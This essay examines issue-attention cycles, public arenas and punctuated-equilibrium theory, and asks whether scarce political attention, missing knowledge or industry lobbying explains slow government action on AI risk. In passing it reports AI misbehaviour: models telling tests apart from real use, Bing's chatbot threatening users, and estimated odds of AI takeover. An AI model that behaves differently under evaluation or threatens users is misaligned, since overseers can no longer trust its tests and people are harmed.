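# Issue-attention cycles and competing priorities as limits on acting on AI risk

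## How public issues gain and lose attention

In an issue-attention cycle, public interest in a problem rises quickly and then fades while the problem remains. The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), mainly with pollution in mind. If it also holds for artificial intelligence, it might help explain why governments do less about AI risk than the warnings seem to call for. AI risk means the chance of serious harm from advanced AI, including catastrophe. The term covers harms as different as lost jobs and the loss of human control over AI systems, so a poll about one is weak evidence of opinion about the other.

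Many Americans worry about AI. In a September 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

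People can fear that AI might cause human extinction and still vote on other issues, such as the price of health insurance. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities before the November elections. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

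### Concern, salience and the three agendas

These answers do not conflict, because the pollsters were measuring different things. Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue. Salience is how high the issue ranks against others, whether in people's minds, in the news or in a government's work. A respondent can say she is very worried about AI, crime and hospital bills all at once. But to measure salience among the public, pollsters typically ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. The political scientist John Mueller (1996) called this question "something of a contest", in which people pick one irritant from all the calamities in that day's news. An issue can therefore go unpicked for years without anyone becoming less worried about it.

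Public support for acting on an issue can persist after attention to it fades, as happened with the environment in the United States after 1970. The Harris poll asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the next president or Congress to do something about, and the share who answered pollution or ecology dropped sharply after 1970. *Environment an enduring concern*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, offers two reasons. Other issues were rising, and people tend to answer such questions with whatever dominates the news, where the environment had rarely been prominent since 1972 apart from the occasional oil spill. Dunlap and Scarce (1991) reviewed a wide range of national trend data in *Environmental problems and protection* and found that support for protecting the environment had persisted and had recently risen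 substantially.

*Public opinion on the environment*, a later article in the same magazine, Resources, suggests an explanation for this gap that fits AI badly: once a society agrees on its ends, people leave the means to their elected representatives and turn to other things, so low salience is a sign of trust. In the September AP-NORC survey, Ortutay and Sanders reported, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI, and few thought either party had an advantage in handling it. Some of that disapproval is surely of Trump in general, but the public does not seem to have handed AI over to its representatives and stopped worrying.

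Salience also depends on whose attention is being measured. An agenda is the short list of issues that a group is paying attention to at a given time, and researchers usually separate the media, public and government agendas. They can measure the media agenda from counts of news stories, the public agenda from polls that ask people to name the most important problem, and the government agenda from hearings, bills and speeches. These agendas influence one another. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were and compared the answers with the news those voters were getting. They found a close match, but such a match can't establish whether voters were following the media or the media were following voters.

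Government attention to AI does not guarantee action on its risks, because most of that attention can go to competing with other countries. The American president is paying attention to AI, but he has pushed back against slowing its development because, as Ortutay and Sanders noted, he is concerned that China would gain an advantage.

### Downs's five stages

Downs thought the public's sense of crisis has less to do with real conditions than with a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom. He divided the cycle into five stages, which could vary in length but would almost always come in the same order.

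In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually far worse then than they will be once people take an interest. Downs gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. A dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, typically ends the stage. AI fits this pattern less well because most of the harm people fear from it lies in the future, so the public may well take an interest before conditions are at their worst.

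Downs called the next stage alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. The public becomes alarmed about a problem and confident that society can solve it fairly soon. He attributed this confidence to American political culture. Voters press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution. Americans also tend to see obstacles to progress as lying outside the structure of their society, so they believe enough effort will remove them without fundamental changes to society. People soon lose this confidence when they look closely at what a solution involves.

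People then start to realise what significant progress would require. A solution would take a great deal of money and sacrifices from large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit people, often millions of them. Cars, for example, cause congestion and much of the smog, but they also let millions of Americans go where they like. The public hopes at first for a technical fix, and sometimes one is found that costs only money. Downs thought this unlikely for the most pressing social problems, since they usually involve one group exploiting another or denying it something. His hardest example was the suburbs, where poor and Black families could not get equal access unless middle-class whites gave up a separation that they valued.

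The fourth stage, a gradual decline of intense public interest, begins almost imperceptibly. As more people realise how difficult a solution would be and how much they would have to give up, some get discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. Most feel some mixture of these. *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI* (Fortunato and Penteado, 2018), a Brazilian review of the cycle and later research on it, quotes a passage in which Downs says the media move to a new problem as soon as they realise that the old one is threatening many people and boring even more. By then another issue is usually in the stage of alarmed discovery and has the advantage of being new.

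Downs's account doesn't separate two mechanisms. People lose interest when they learn what they would have to give up to solve a problem, and newer issues draw their attention away. If the first is the main cause, attention to AI risk should fade even in a quiet year, once people see what they would have to give up for safety. If competition from other issues is the main cause, attention should fade when a war or a recession breaks out, whether or not people know what safety would require.

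In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a "twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest". Its position is still different from where it started, because the government may have set up new institutions and programmes while interest was high. Downs expected these almost always to persist and often to have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty and still running, though underfunded, when he wrote. But Congress replaced the office with a successor agency in 1975 and abolished the successor in 1981, though some of its programmes, including Head Start, continued in other departments. More generally, Downs argued that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention and effort, on average, than problems the public has never discovered. On this view, even a short burst of alarm about AI could leave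 something useful behind.

### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs thought that the problems most likely to go through this cycle share three characteristics to some degree. First, most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does. The sufferers may number in the millions, but he put them at usually less than 15% of the population, so most people have nothing in their own lives to keep their attention on the problem. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. For instance, car owners and the highway lobby gained from the rule that kept fuel-tax revenue away from the public transport that poor city-dwellers badly needed.

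Finally, the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. When television showed riots every night, people paid attention to their causes, but interest fell sharply when the riots ceased, or at least when the cameras left. Downs, quoted in Gabrielle Simonpoli's student guide to the cycle, explained that a problem has to stay dramatic to hold public interest because much of the public takes its news as a form of entertainment.

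How well AI fits these conditions depends on the harm. An AI catastrophe clearly meets the condition that most people are not suffering from the problem, since nobody has suffered one yet. It plausibly also meets the condition that the problem comes from something that benefits many people or a powerful few, because the companies that build the most powerful systems profit from them and many people find them useful. Whether the issue is dull is harder to say. Films about machines escaping human control have drawn large audiences for decades, but news crews have little to film between incidents.

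Job losses fit the issue-attention cycle less well. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was people losing jobs to AI, including his own. If enough people came to be in his position, they would not need the news to remind them of the problem. Local harms also fit the cycle less well. In a poll that EconoTimes reported, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

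Pollution was also an awkward fit, and for that reason Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues. Fortunato and Penteado set out his five reasons:

- Many forms of pollution are visible and plainly threatening.
- Pollution threatens a large part of the population, where most social problems hurt a minority.
- People can blame it on a small group of rich and powerful villains, who could supposedly stop it if they wanted to.
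- Fighting pollution can support an industry of its own, with a commercial interest in keeping the effort going. Downs had already noticed companies putting "eco" in their names.
- Environmental improvement is a vague enough idea that almost anyone can present a favourite cause as part of it.

Pollution is visible and widespread, so it fits poorly with Downs's condition that most people do not suffer from the problem. Having villains to blame also helps sustain attention, because it lets the majority believe that somebody else will pay. Downs still expected the environment to reach the last stage of the cycle eventually. In 1972 he placed the American public in the third stage, just beginning to see that a cleaner country might mean giving up some of the housing, cars and appliances it also wanted.

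Whether Downs was right depends on the kind of poll. Within a few years of his article, the Harris question about the biggest problems, which measures salience, showed the decline he predicted. The measures of concern that Dunlap and Scarce collected still showed no decline two decades later. A test of the cycle on AI could also give opposite answers, depending on whether the polls measured salience or concern.

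### Focusing events and policy windows

Downs was vague about how a cycle starts, attributing it to a dramatic series of events "or other reasons". In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the trigger, a focusing event, more precisely. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same moment, so officials and established interests get no head start in deciding how to describe it.

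*Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage from the month of the Sandy Hook school killings, relays an account by Danny Hayes of George Washington University. A mass shooting brings a surge in news coverage, which then declines unless new events renew journalists' interest. The public's concerns also shift to other issues.

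Hayes added that the media find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus. If so, the breadth of worry about AI may make it harder for the issue to get coverage, because reporters have less conflict to report. But the parties do differ in their degree of worry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

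John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of what an issue needs besides attention to become law. It describes three streams that run largely independently of one another. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to regard as needing action. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and revise, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Advocates who have no proposal ready when the window opens will probably miss it.

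The American climate bill of 2009 shows how an opportunity to pass a law can arise and then close. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) traces the opportunity to 2007, when Al Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the UN's climate panel after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* had brought global warming into the mainstream. Environmental groups had a proposal, a cap-and-trade law that would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits within the limit, and by some estimates they spent nearly $100 million campaigning for it. The 2008 election then brought in a sympathetic president and larger Democratic majorities in both houses of Congress.

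By 2011 the bill was dead. A recession and the fight over health care reform had taken over the agenda, and well-funded opponents stalled until the 2010 elections were close. In this case, concern fell along with salience. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they worried a great deal about global warming dropped 13 points in three years, to 28% in March 2010. A month later the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. This was a very clear focusing event, and it came when there was already a bill it could have helped. Guber and Bosso judge that even the searing pictures of the spill had no impact. Part of the reason may be that an oil spill raises concern about drilling more than about warming, but political conditions had also become unfavorable by then, and more footage was unlikely to change them.

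### How firm the pattern is

Downs arrived at his cycle by watching American politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985), who looked for the cycle in the records of US federal agencies, observed in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that he had worked from his perception of the ecology issue and had not analyzed salience quantitatively. They also found him ambiguous about how widely the cycle applies. He says it affects "most key domestic problems", but three pages later he says "not all major social problems" go through it.

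They also noticed a further gap, which matters more for AI. Downs never made clear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If they realise it after, an agency or programme already exists and will not dissolve just because the public has lost interest. If they realise it before, the public may lose interest before any agency or programme exists.

Researchers since then have disagreed about the evidence. Fortunato and Penteado report that Michael Howlett objected in 2000 that the supposed cycle is really a straight line of stages, that its scope is too vague, and that empirical studies had found no sign of it. They think he was mistaken about the studies. In their reading, Katherine McComas and James Shanahan had confirmed the rise and fall in coverage of climate change in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995, but attributed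 it more to the stories journalists construct than to the nature of the issue.

The theory is also hard to falsify. Its stages can last any length of time, so an issue that stays prominent for a decade may be in a long second stage, and one that regains attention may be in one of the brief revivals that belong to the fifth. Almost any history of attention fits the theory in hindsight. The cycle yields a testable forecast about AI only if someone specifies in advance how far attention should fall, on whose agenda, and by when.

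## The case that scarce attention is what limits action on AI risk

Someone who rejects Downs's five stages can still think that scarce attention is the main reason governments do so little about AI risk. The argument needs only four premises:

1. Any institution that could act on AI risk, such as a newspaper, a legislature or a cabinet, can deal with only a few issues at a time.
2. Specialised bodies can make small adjustments on their own, but large changes in policy need attention from the people at the top.
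3. Those people pay attention to AI risk only briefly before other issues replace it.
4. Experts already know of measures that would reduce the risk substantially.

Conclusion: known dangers go unaddressed, and more research will not change that unless AI risk also gets more attention at the top.

Scarce attention could prevent action on AI risk even if nobody acted in bad faith. A cabinet whose members all believe the warnings about AI and take no money from AI companies could still spend the whole year on a war and a budget. Its inaction on AI would be hard to explain by lobbying.

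### Competition for space in public forums

The claim that institutions can deal with only a few issues at a time draws heavily on the work of the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), they treated public attention as a scarce resource and asked which problems get it. Their public arenas model starts from the observation that many harmful conditions exist but only a few become recognised social problems.

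Arenas are forums where people discuss social problems or act on them, such as legislatures, the news media, courts, films, religious organisations and charitable foundations. Each has a carrying capacity, the number of issues it can handle at once. Maratea gives examples in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*: a newspaper has only so many columns, a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation has only so much money to give away. Unless an arena's capacity grows, a new issue will probably push out another.

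Hilgartner and Bosk proposed five principles that decide which problems get in:

- Advocates have to present the problem dramatically and persuasively.
- They have to keep it fresh by tying it to current events, without repeating themselves so often that the audience tires of it.
- A problem does better if powerful political or economic interests take it up.
- Every arena has its own way of working, which affects what it can use.
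- A problem does better if it touches on something the culture is already preoccupied with.

An AI catastrophe is dramatic, and people have for centuries told stories about creations that turn on their makers. But the warning that AI might kill everyone loses novelty because it changes little from year to year. It also fits poorly with how most public arenas work, since a reporter needs something that happened today and a committee usually needs a bill or a scandal. Among powerful interests, the heads of some leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe, but their companies make money by building the systems they warn about.

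The arenas are connected, so a problem that succeeds in one can spread quickly to the others. This feedback helps explain why attention rises so abruptly. The blog post *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna (2015) on the steep hierarchy that results. A few problems become celebrities. A larger number get some public attention, which communities of professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain. Most stay on the margins. AI catastrophe is probably in the middle group, because it has a dedicated community of researchers and campaigners and occasionally makes headlines.

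The model predates the web, which has given problems almost unlimited space. Maratea found that blogs had made the competition between problems faster and somewhat more open to outsiders. But readers had no more time than before, and they gathered around a few sites. Almost 90% of blogs got fewer than 100 hits a day, and bloggers still needed the traditional press to take up their claims. Ministers still have limited time too, even if space in print may no longer be scarce.

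A food scare from 2000 shows the competition for attention in the case of another new technology. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, describe StarLink, a genetically modified corn that American regulators had approved only for animal feed. The environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected it had got into human food, so he sent taco shells to a laboratory. After the laboratory found StarLink in them, he looked for a sympathetic reporter at the *Washington Post*. Four days after the story ran, Kraft recalled its taco shells nationwide. In December, news reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known since 1997 that the corn was in the food supply.

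This was close to an ideal focusing event for campaigners because it involved a household product, a big company and a possible cover-up. Press attention to plant biotechnology reached a record. Yet the public's concern stayed minimal, and regulation changed incrementally at most. Nisbet and Huge partly blame the timing, because the scare came during a very close presidential race and the fight over the Florida vote count then drew attention away from it.

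The StarLink scare is a good example of a limited carrying capacity, but the election may not be the main reason it changed little. It might well have changed little in a quiet year too. Editors had for decades left plant biotechnology to business and science reporters, and they did so again with StarLink. Federal agencies had also decided years earlier to consider only a narrow range of short-term health and environmental questions.

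### Many issues in parallel, few at the top

Leaders' limited capacity to handle issues matters more because governments usually can't make large changes without them. The political scientists Jones and Baumgartner (2005) offer an explanation in *The Politics of Attention*. A government can work on thousands of issues in parallel by delegating them to agencies, committees and other specialised bodies, but a president or a full legislature comes much closer to handling issues one at a time. A standards agency can keep revising its tests for AI models while the president is busy with a war, but it can't give itself the power to stop a company from training a model.

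The specialists also tend to keep policy where it is. The officials, companies and experts who deal with an issue every day come to share an understanding of it and filter out information that doesn't fit. For a long time, the people in charge of pesticide policy wanted to grow more food and treated the environmental damage as irrelevant. When such an issue reaches the top, outsiders who see it differently get involved, and policy often changes a lot. The result is punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes sharply when attention shifts.

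The best-known evidence for this comes from the American federal budget. Jones, Baumgartner and James True divided federal spending since 1947 into several dozen categories. They adjusted for inflation, calculated each category's annual percentage change, and combined the changes into a single distribution.

If officials responded to problems in proportion to their size, they would weigh many separate signals about a problem such as crime and raise or lower spending to match. The sum of many roughly independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, even if the individual influences do not. The distribution of budget changes should therefore include many small and moderate changes and almost no enormous ones.

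The actual distribution of budget changes has a much taller peak than a bell curve around the middle, where spending hardly changes from its usual path. It also has fewer moderate changes and far more huge ones. Kurtosis, which measures this shape, is 3 for a bell curve and far higher for the budget changes. In a bell curve, a change more than four standard deviations from the mean should turn up about once in 16,000 observations. The budget data contain quite a few changes of that size in only a few thousand observations.

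So officials mostly ignore a problem and occasionally overreact to it. Scarce attention could produce this pattern, but so could the difficulty of getting agreement. Either house of Congress or the president can block a budget change, and pressure then builds until the blockage gives way, which produces the same mixture of tiny and huge changes. Jones and Baumgartner include such institutional obstacles in their explanation. They also found that changes in the number of congressional hearings were less extreme than changes in budgets. Hearings are a fairly direct measure of attention, so at least some of the extra jumpiness in budgets probably comes from the difficulty of getting agreement.

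Jones and Baumgartner's findings on knowledge support the attention argument more clearly. People who want something from the government bombard policymakers with facts and figures, many of them biased. Jones and Baumgartner conclude that this information has many flaws but that "scarcity is not typically an issue". Sorting through it and deciding what deserves action is harder. They were writing about American policy in general, however, and AI may be an exception because AI companies know things about their models that nobody else does.

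Jones and Baumgartner are more optimistic than the attention argument might suggest. They think democracies respond to information, though in bursts, and that comfortable arrangements between insiders eventually break down. On their account, governments would neglect AI risk for years and then do a great deal about it quickly. That is reassuring only if the worst harms don't happen before governments act. A law rushed through after a disaster could also be a bad one.

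### Who makes this argument about AI

Researchers on AI risk were slow to take an interest in this. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) complained that the field had produced many ideas about what governments should do and very little about how governments come to act. They relied mainly on Kingdon's three streams and left punctuated equilibrium to later researchers, but they describe officials in much the same way as that theory does. Decision-makers "have to ration their time between problems", and they rarely have enough time to understand a problem or even to work out what they want.

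Perry and Uuk applied the idea of a policy window to AI. If only governments can solve a problem, such as an arms race between countries, the solution can pass only while a window is open. Windows open rarely and close easily. Bill Clinton made health care reform a priority of his 1992 campaign, but his administration's failure to pass a bill closed the window. People worried about AI should therefore ask how many chances they will have to pass a solution.

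Perry and Uuk therefore advise advocates to learn to use focusing events, such as AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which got a lot of attention, especially in China. They also suggest collecting indicators and past failures of AI systems that make the problem easier to see, though they warn that this could backfire. They recommend that advocates get to know officials by working on nearer-term AI issues, because using a policy window requires access to decision-makers. Perry and Uuk strongly imply, without quite saying, that advocates should have proposals ready before a window opens. Most proposals fail because they are unworkable, expensive or unpopular, and a window is too short to find that out.

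However, they also observe that different policies provoke different kinds of politics, which weakens the attention argument. A basic income to deal with unemployment caused by AI would move a lot of money between classes and become a national controversy. Safety standards for AI are regulation, which the public does not usually follow, so the fight would mostly involve regulators, experts and business. If that is right, some important measures could pass without much attention from anyone else, and the outcome would depend more on who wins among these groups than on how crowded the national agenda is.

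Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, made a blunter case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks people who want to reduce AI risk already know enough to act and should put much more of their effort into advocacy. He admits he has a stake in this, since his organisation does advocacy.

Segerie's evidence that useful measures go unused is fairly good. SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score to Anthropic, at 35%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 59%. Governments have also been slow. Companies that make DNA to order could screen those orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is cheap and has many supporters, and even the American government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it is still not mandatory. Segerie also quotes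 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem.

It is less clear how much those measures would help. Segerie grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to ensure that an AI far more capable than humans reliably does what they want. A commenter on the post doubted that current best practices were sufficient. A company that combined the best practices of the whole industry would still score 41 points below the maximum on SaferAI's scale. So the premise that experts already know what to do seems right for many nearer-term dangers but doubtful for the largest one, a misaligned superintelligence.

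Segerie also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of how political will could change the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt put the risk at about 45% if the world tries about as hard as it does today, and at about 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. He later raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one person's guesses, and the size of the revision suggests they are very uncertain.

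Segerie's diagnosis differs from the attention argument in one important way. He puts most of the blame on ignorance. By his estimate, most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a single serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He describes four levels that a policymaker can reach:

- Level 0 is knowing that serious people think there is a big problem.
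- Level 1 is being convinced of it.
- Level 2 is pushing for safety.
- Level 3 is doing so even at some cost.

He thinks at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached level 0. Competing priorities can't have crowded out an issue that these people had never heard of.

His figures for the US Congress also fit badly with the premise that attention to AI risk is brief. Forty current members, about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, an AI that could match people at most mental work. Only a handful had done so in early 2023, and the number has since doubled roughly every five and a half months. Attention has therefore grown for three years, though it may still be shallow, since Segerie counts only about three members at level 3.

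Some of his other evidence is weaker than it looks. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover", but searching for one word is a poor way to measure concern. A commenter had an AI model read the submissions for their meaning and found that 108 of them (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that fewer than 1% explicitly discussed extinction or human disempowerment. Both may be right, and 7% is still low.

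He returns to scarce attention to explain why ignorance is so hard to cure. He cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on long doorstep conversations with voters, one of the most effective methods of persuasion researchers have found. By his reading, a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, will achieve almost nothing. The comparison may be too gloomy, because learning about unfamiliar problems is part of an official's job. Still, his conclusion that officials need to hear the same thing many times from independent people seems sensible, and it fits Hilgartner and Bosk's view that attention to a problem in one arena can spread to others.

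American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and Segerie would like at least as many advocates as researchers. He also wants groups that privately fear a catastrophe to say so publicly and agree on a few shared demands. He recommends that they prepare their analysis and build relationships before the next crisis, because officials in a hurry take proposals from people they already trust. When the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed governments, his own organization, CeSIA, tried to use the opportunity but, he says, was too slow.

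The most serious objection is that policymakers may have heard the warnings and not believed them. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, said after the AI summit in Delhi that global policy circles find talk of very powerful AI impolite and slightly discrediting, because they hear it as an American project. Segerie answers that this calls for advocates independent of the American companies, and he points out that Ball himself changed some minds in Delhi. But people who have considered a warning and rejected it have already given it their attention, and more publicity could just give them more occasions to reject it.

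### Whether AI meets Downs's three conditions

Downs thought attention fades from a problem when most people do not suffer from it, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting. The premise that attention to AI risk is brief would be better supported if AI had these characteristics, which have to be checked separately for AI data centres, job losses and catastrophe.

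Data centres fit the first two conditions well at the national level. Only a small minority live near one, and the benefits go to the companies and to users everywhere else. But nearly all the residents of one town may be affected, and a data centre could be the biggest item on their council's agenda that year. Downs expected people to lose heart when they saw what they would have to give up, but residents who block a data centre give up very little, because they can go on using AI that runs in another town. The buildings are dull to look at, but every new planning application gives people a fresh reason to be angry. Attention should therefore last wherever companies keep building.

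Job losses fit better, at least for now. Downs listed unemployment among his examples, in the passage that *Issue-attention cycle* reprints. Employers gain when they replace workers with AI, and their customers may too. Layoffs also tend to arrive one company at a time, so news about them becomes repetitive. Job losses would fit less well if AI threatened office work in general, because many people who still have jobs would then fear losing them. Downs also acknowledged that parts of a faded problem can become attached to a later, dominant one. Job losses from AI could easily become part of the economy as an issue, and voters almost always care about the economy.

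Catastrophe is the hardest case to judge. It meets Downs's first condition, but he had in mind problems with a minority of victims, who go on complaining after everyone else has lost interest. A future catastrophe has no victims yet to keep complaining. Perry and Uuk similarly wrote that people have little incentive to organise around risks that are remote, abstract and uncertain. Attention to catastrophe might therefore fade faster than attention to poverty or crime.

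Whether a majority would lose benefits by tackling the causes of catastrophe depends on the remedy. A long pause in AI development would cost investors a great deal and deprive ordinary users of better products. Screening DNA orders would cost the public almost nothing. If unwillingness to make sacrifices were the main obstacle, we would expect governments to have required screening long ago. Their failure to do so suggests that they are not paying attention, or that somebody is blocking the requirement. Many measures aimed at AI companies would also burden a few rich firms, which the public could blame as it blamed polluters.

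The drama of a catastrophe should help hold the public's interest, but it may put officials off. Segerie found that the subject is stigmatized as science fiction. CeSIA itself once removed the risks page from its website after someone persuaded the staff that this would make them look more institutional. Segerie now thinks that was a mistake.

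## The case that the limit lies elsewhere

The attention argument works only if experts already know how to make AI safer and leaders would act on this knowledge if they paid attention for long enough. Some critics doubt that experts know enough. Others think AI companies and competition between countries would block costly measures even if every minister were thinking about them. The researcher Matthew Barnett expected attention to grow by itself as AI became more powerful, and Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thinks more attention would often make policy worse. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to fund research, fight lobbyists, improve laws that are coming anyway or stay out of the news.

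### Too little knowledge

Governments may hesitate because nobody can tell them with confidence how large the risks are or which measures would reduce them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. If governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

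Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments apply extra requirements only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power each time it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Major laws typically take years to draft and put into effect, while the best models improve from month to month.

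Waiting doesn't guarantee good evidence either, because much of it comes from tests before release, which are a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some problems don't show up in standard tests. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Companies also keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests to themselves. Even summarising the published evidence is difficult. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had started issuing updates between editions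 because one report a year was too slow.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a partial solution. Companies and governments can decide in advance which safeguards will apply once a model shows a particular dangerous ability, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before a release. Such triggers can work even if nobody is paying attention at the right moment, but the tests they rely on can miss the dangerous ability.

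The dilemma does not by itself justify waiting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepted the dilemma but ruled out waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. Others have put more weight on the danger of acting too soon. California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most powerful models, and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Also in 2024, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before committing heavily to a policy. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

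Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels tell people what they are eating. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures for AI, including registering models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

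Their survey of adoption counts against the view that knowledge is the main limit. In February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 measures fully in place, while the United States had one, a government institute for AI. European and American officials could read the same research, so a difference in knowledge can't explain much of that gap, although Europeans may be more willing to act when they are unsure. If uncertainty were the main thing holding governments back, measures that reduce it should also have been among the easiest to pass. Bengio and colleagues found that several governments, including the American one, have since begun to introduce more of them.

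Disagreement among experts is a better reason for hesitation. A legislator who hears one distinguished scientist warn of extinction and another dismiss the idea may reasonably do nothing. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then looked for the premises on which opposing arguments clashed. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. For job losses, the figure was 37%.

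The opponents rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, who thinks people overstate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, had similar views of what AI could do at the time, and both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They differed over how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The dispute is therefore largely about how the world works, and evidence could in principle settle it. But more studies of today's models may not settle it if the two sides already agree about those models. Officials may be easier to persuade than podcast guests, who have strong public positions to defend.

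If lack of knowledge is the limit, governments would act first on the harms with the best evidence, whereas on the attention view they would act on whichever harms had recently made headlines. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and much thinner for risks that depend on future capabilities. But they don't think knowledge would be enough, and warn that companies and countries have incentives to neglect safety even when evidence is available.

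### Organised interests and strategic rivalry

A safety rule for AI would impose costs on a handful of companies now and, if it worked, benefit everyone else later. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups tend to do well in such conflicts. Each company has enough at stake to pay for lobbyists, while each citizen has too little at stake to do much. Competition gives companies another reason to resist, because one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

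On this view, companies also help to create the uncertainty that makes governments hesitate. Casper and colleagues compare the AI debate with earlier ones about tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries said for years that the science was too weak to justify action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues criticise Microsoft for never publishing an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. They also found that five of the 17 researchers who had called for a high standard of evidence in an article had business affiliations that the article didn't list. This doesn't show that the 17 were wrong, but it makes it harder to treat the demand for evidence as separate from the industry's interests.

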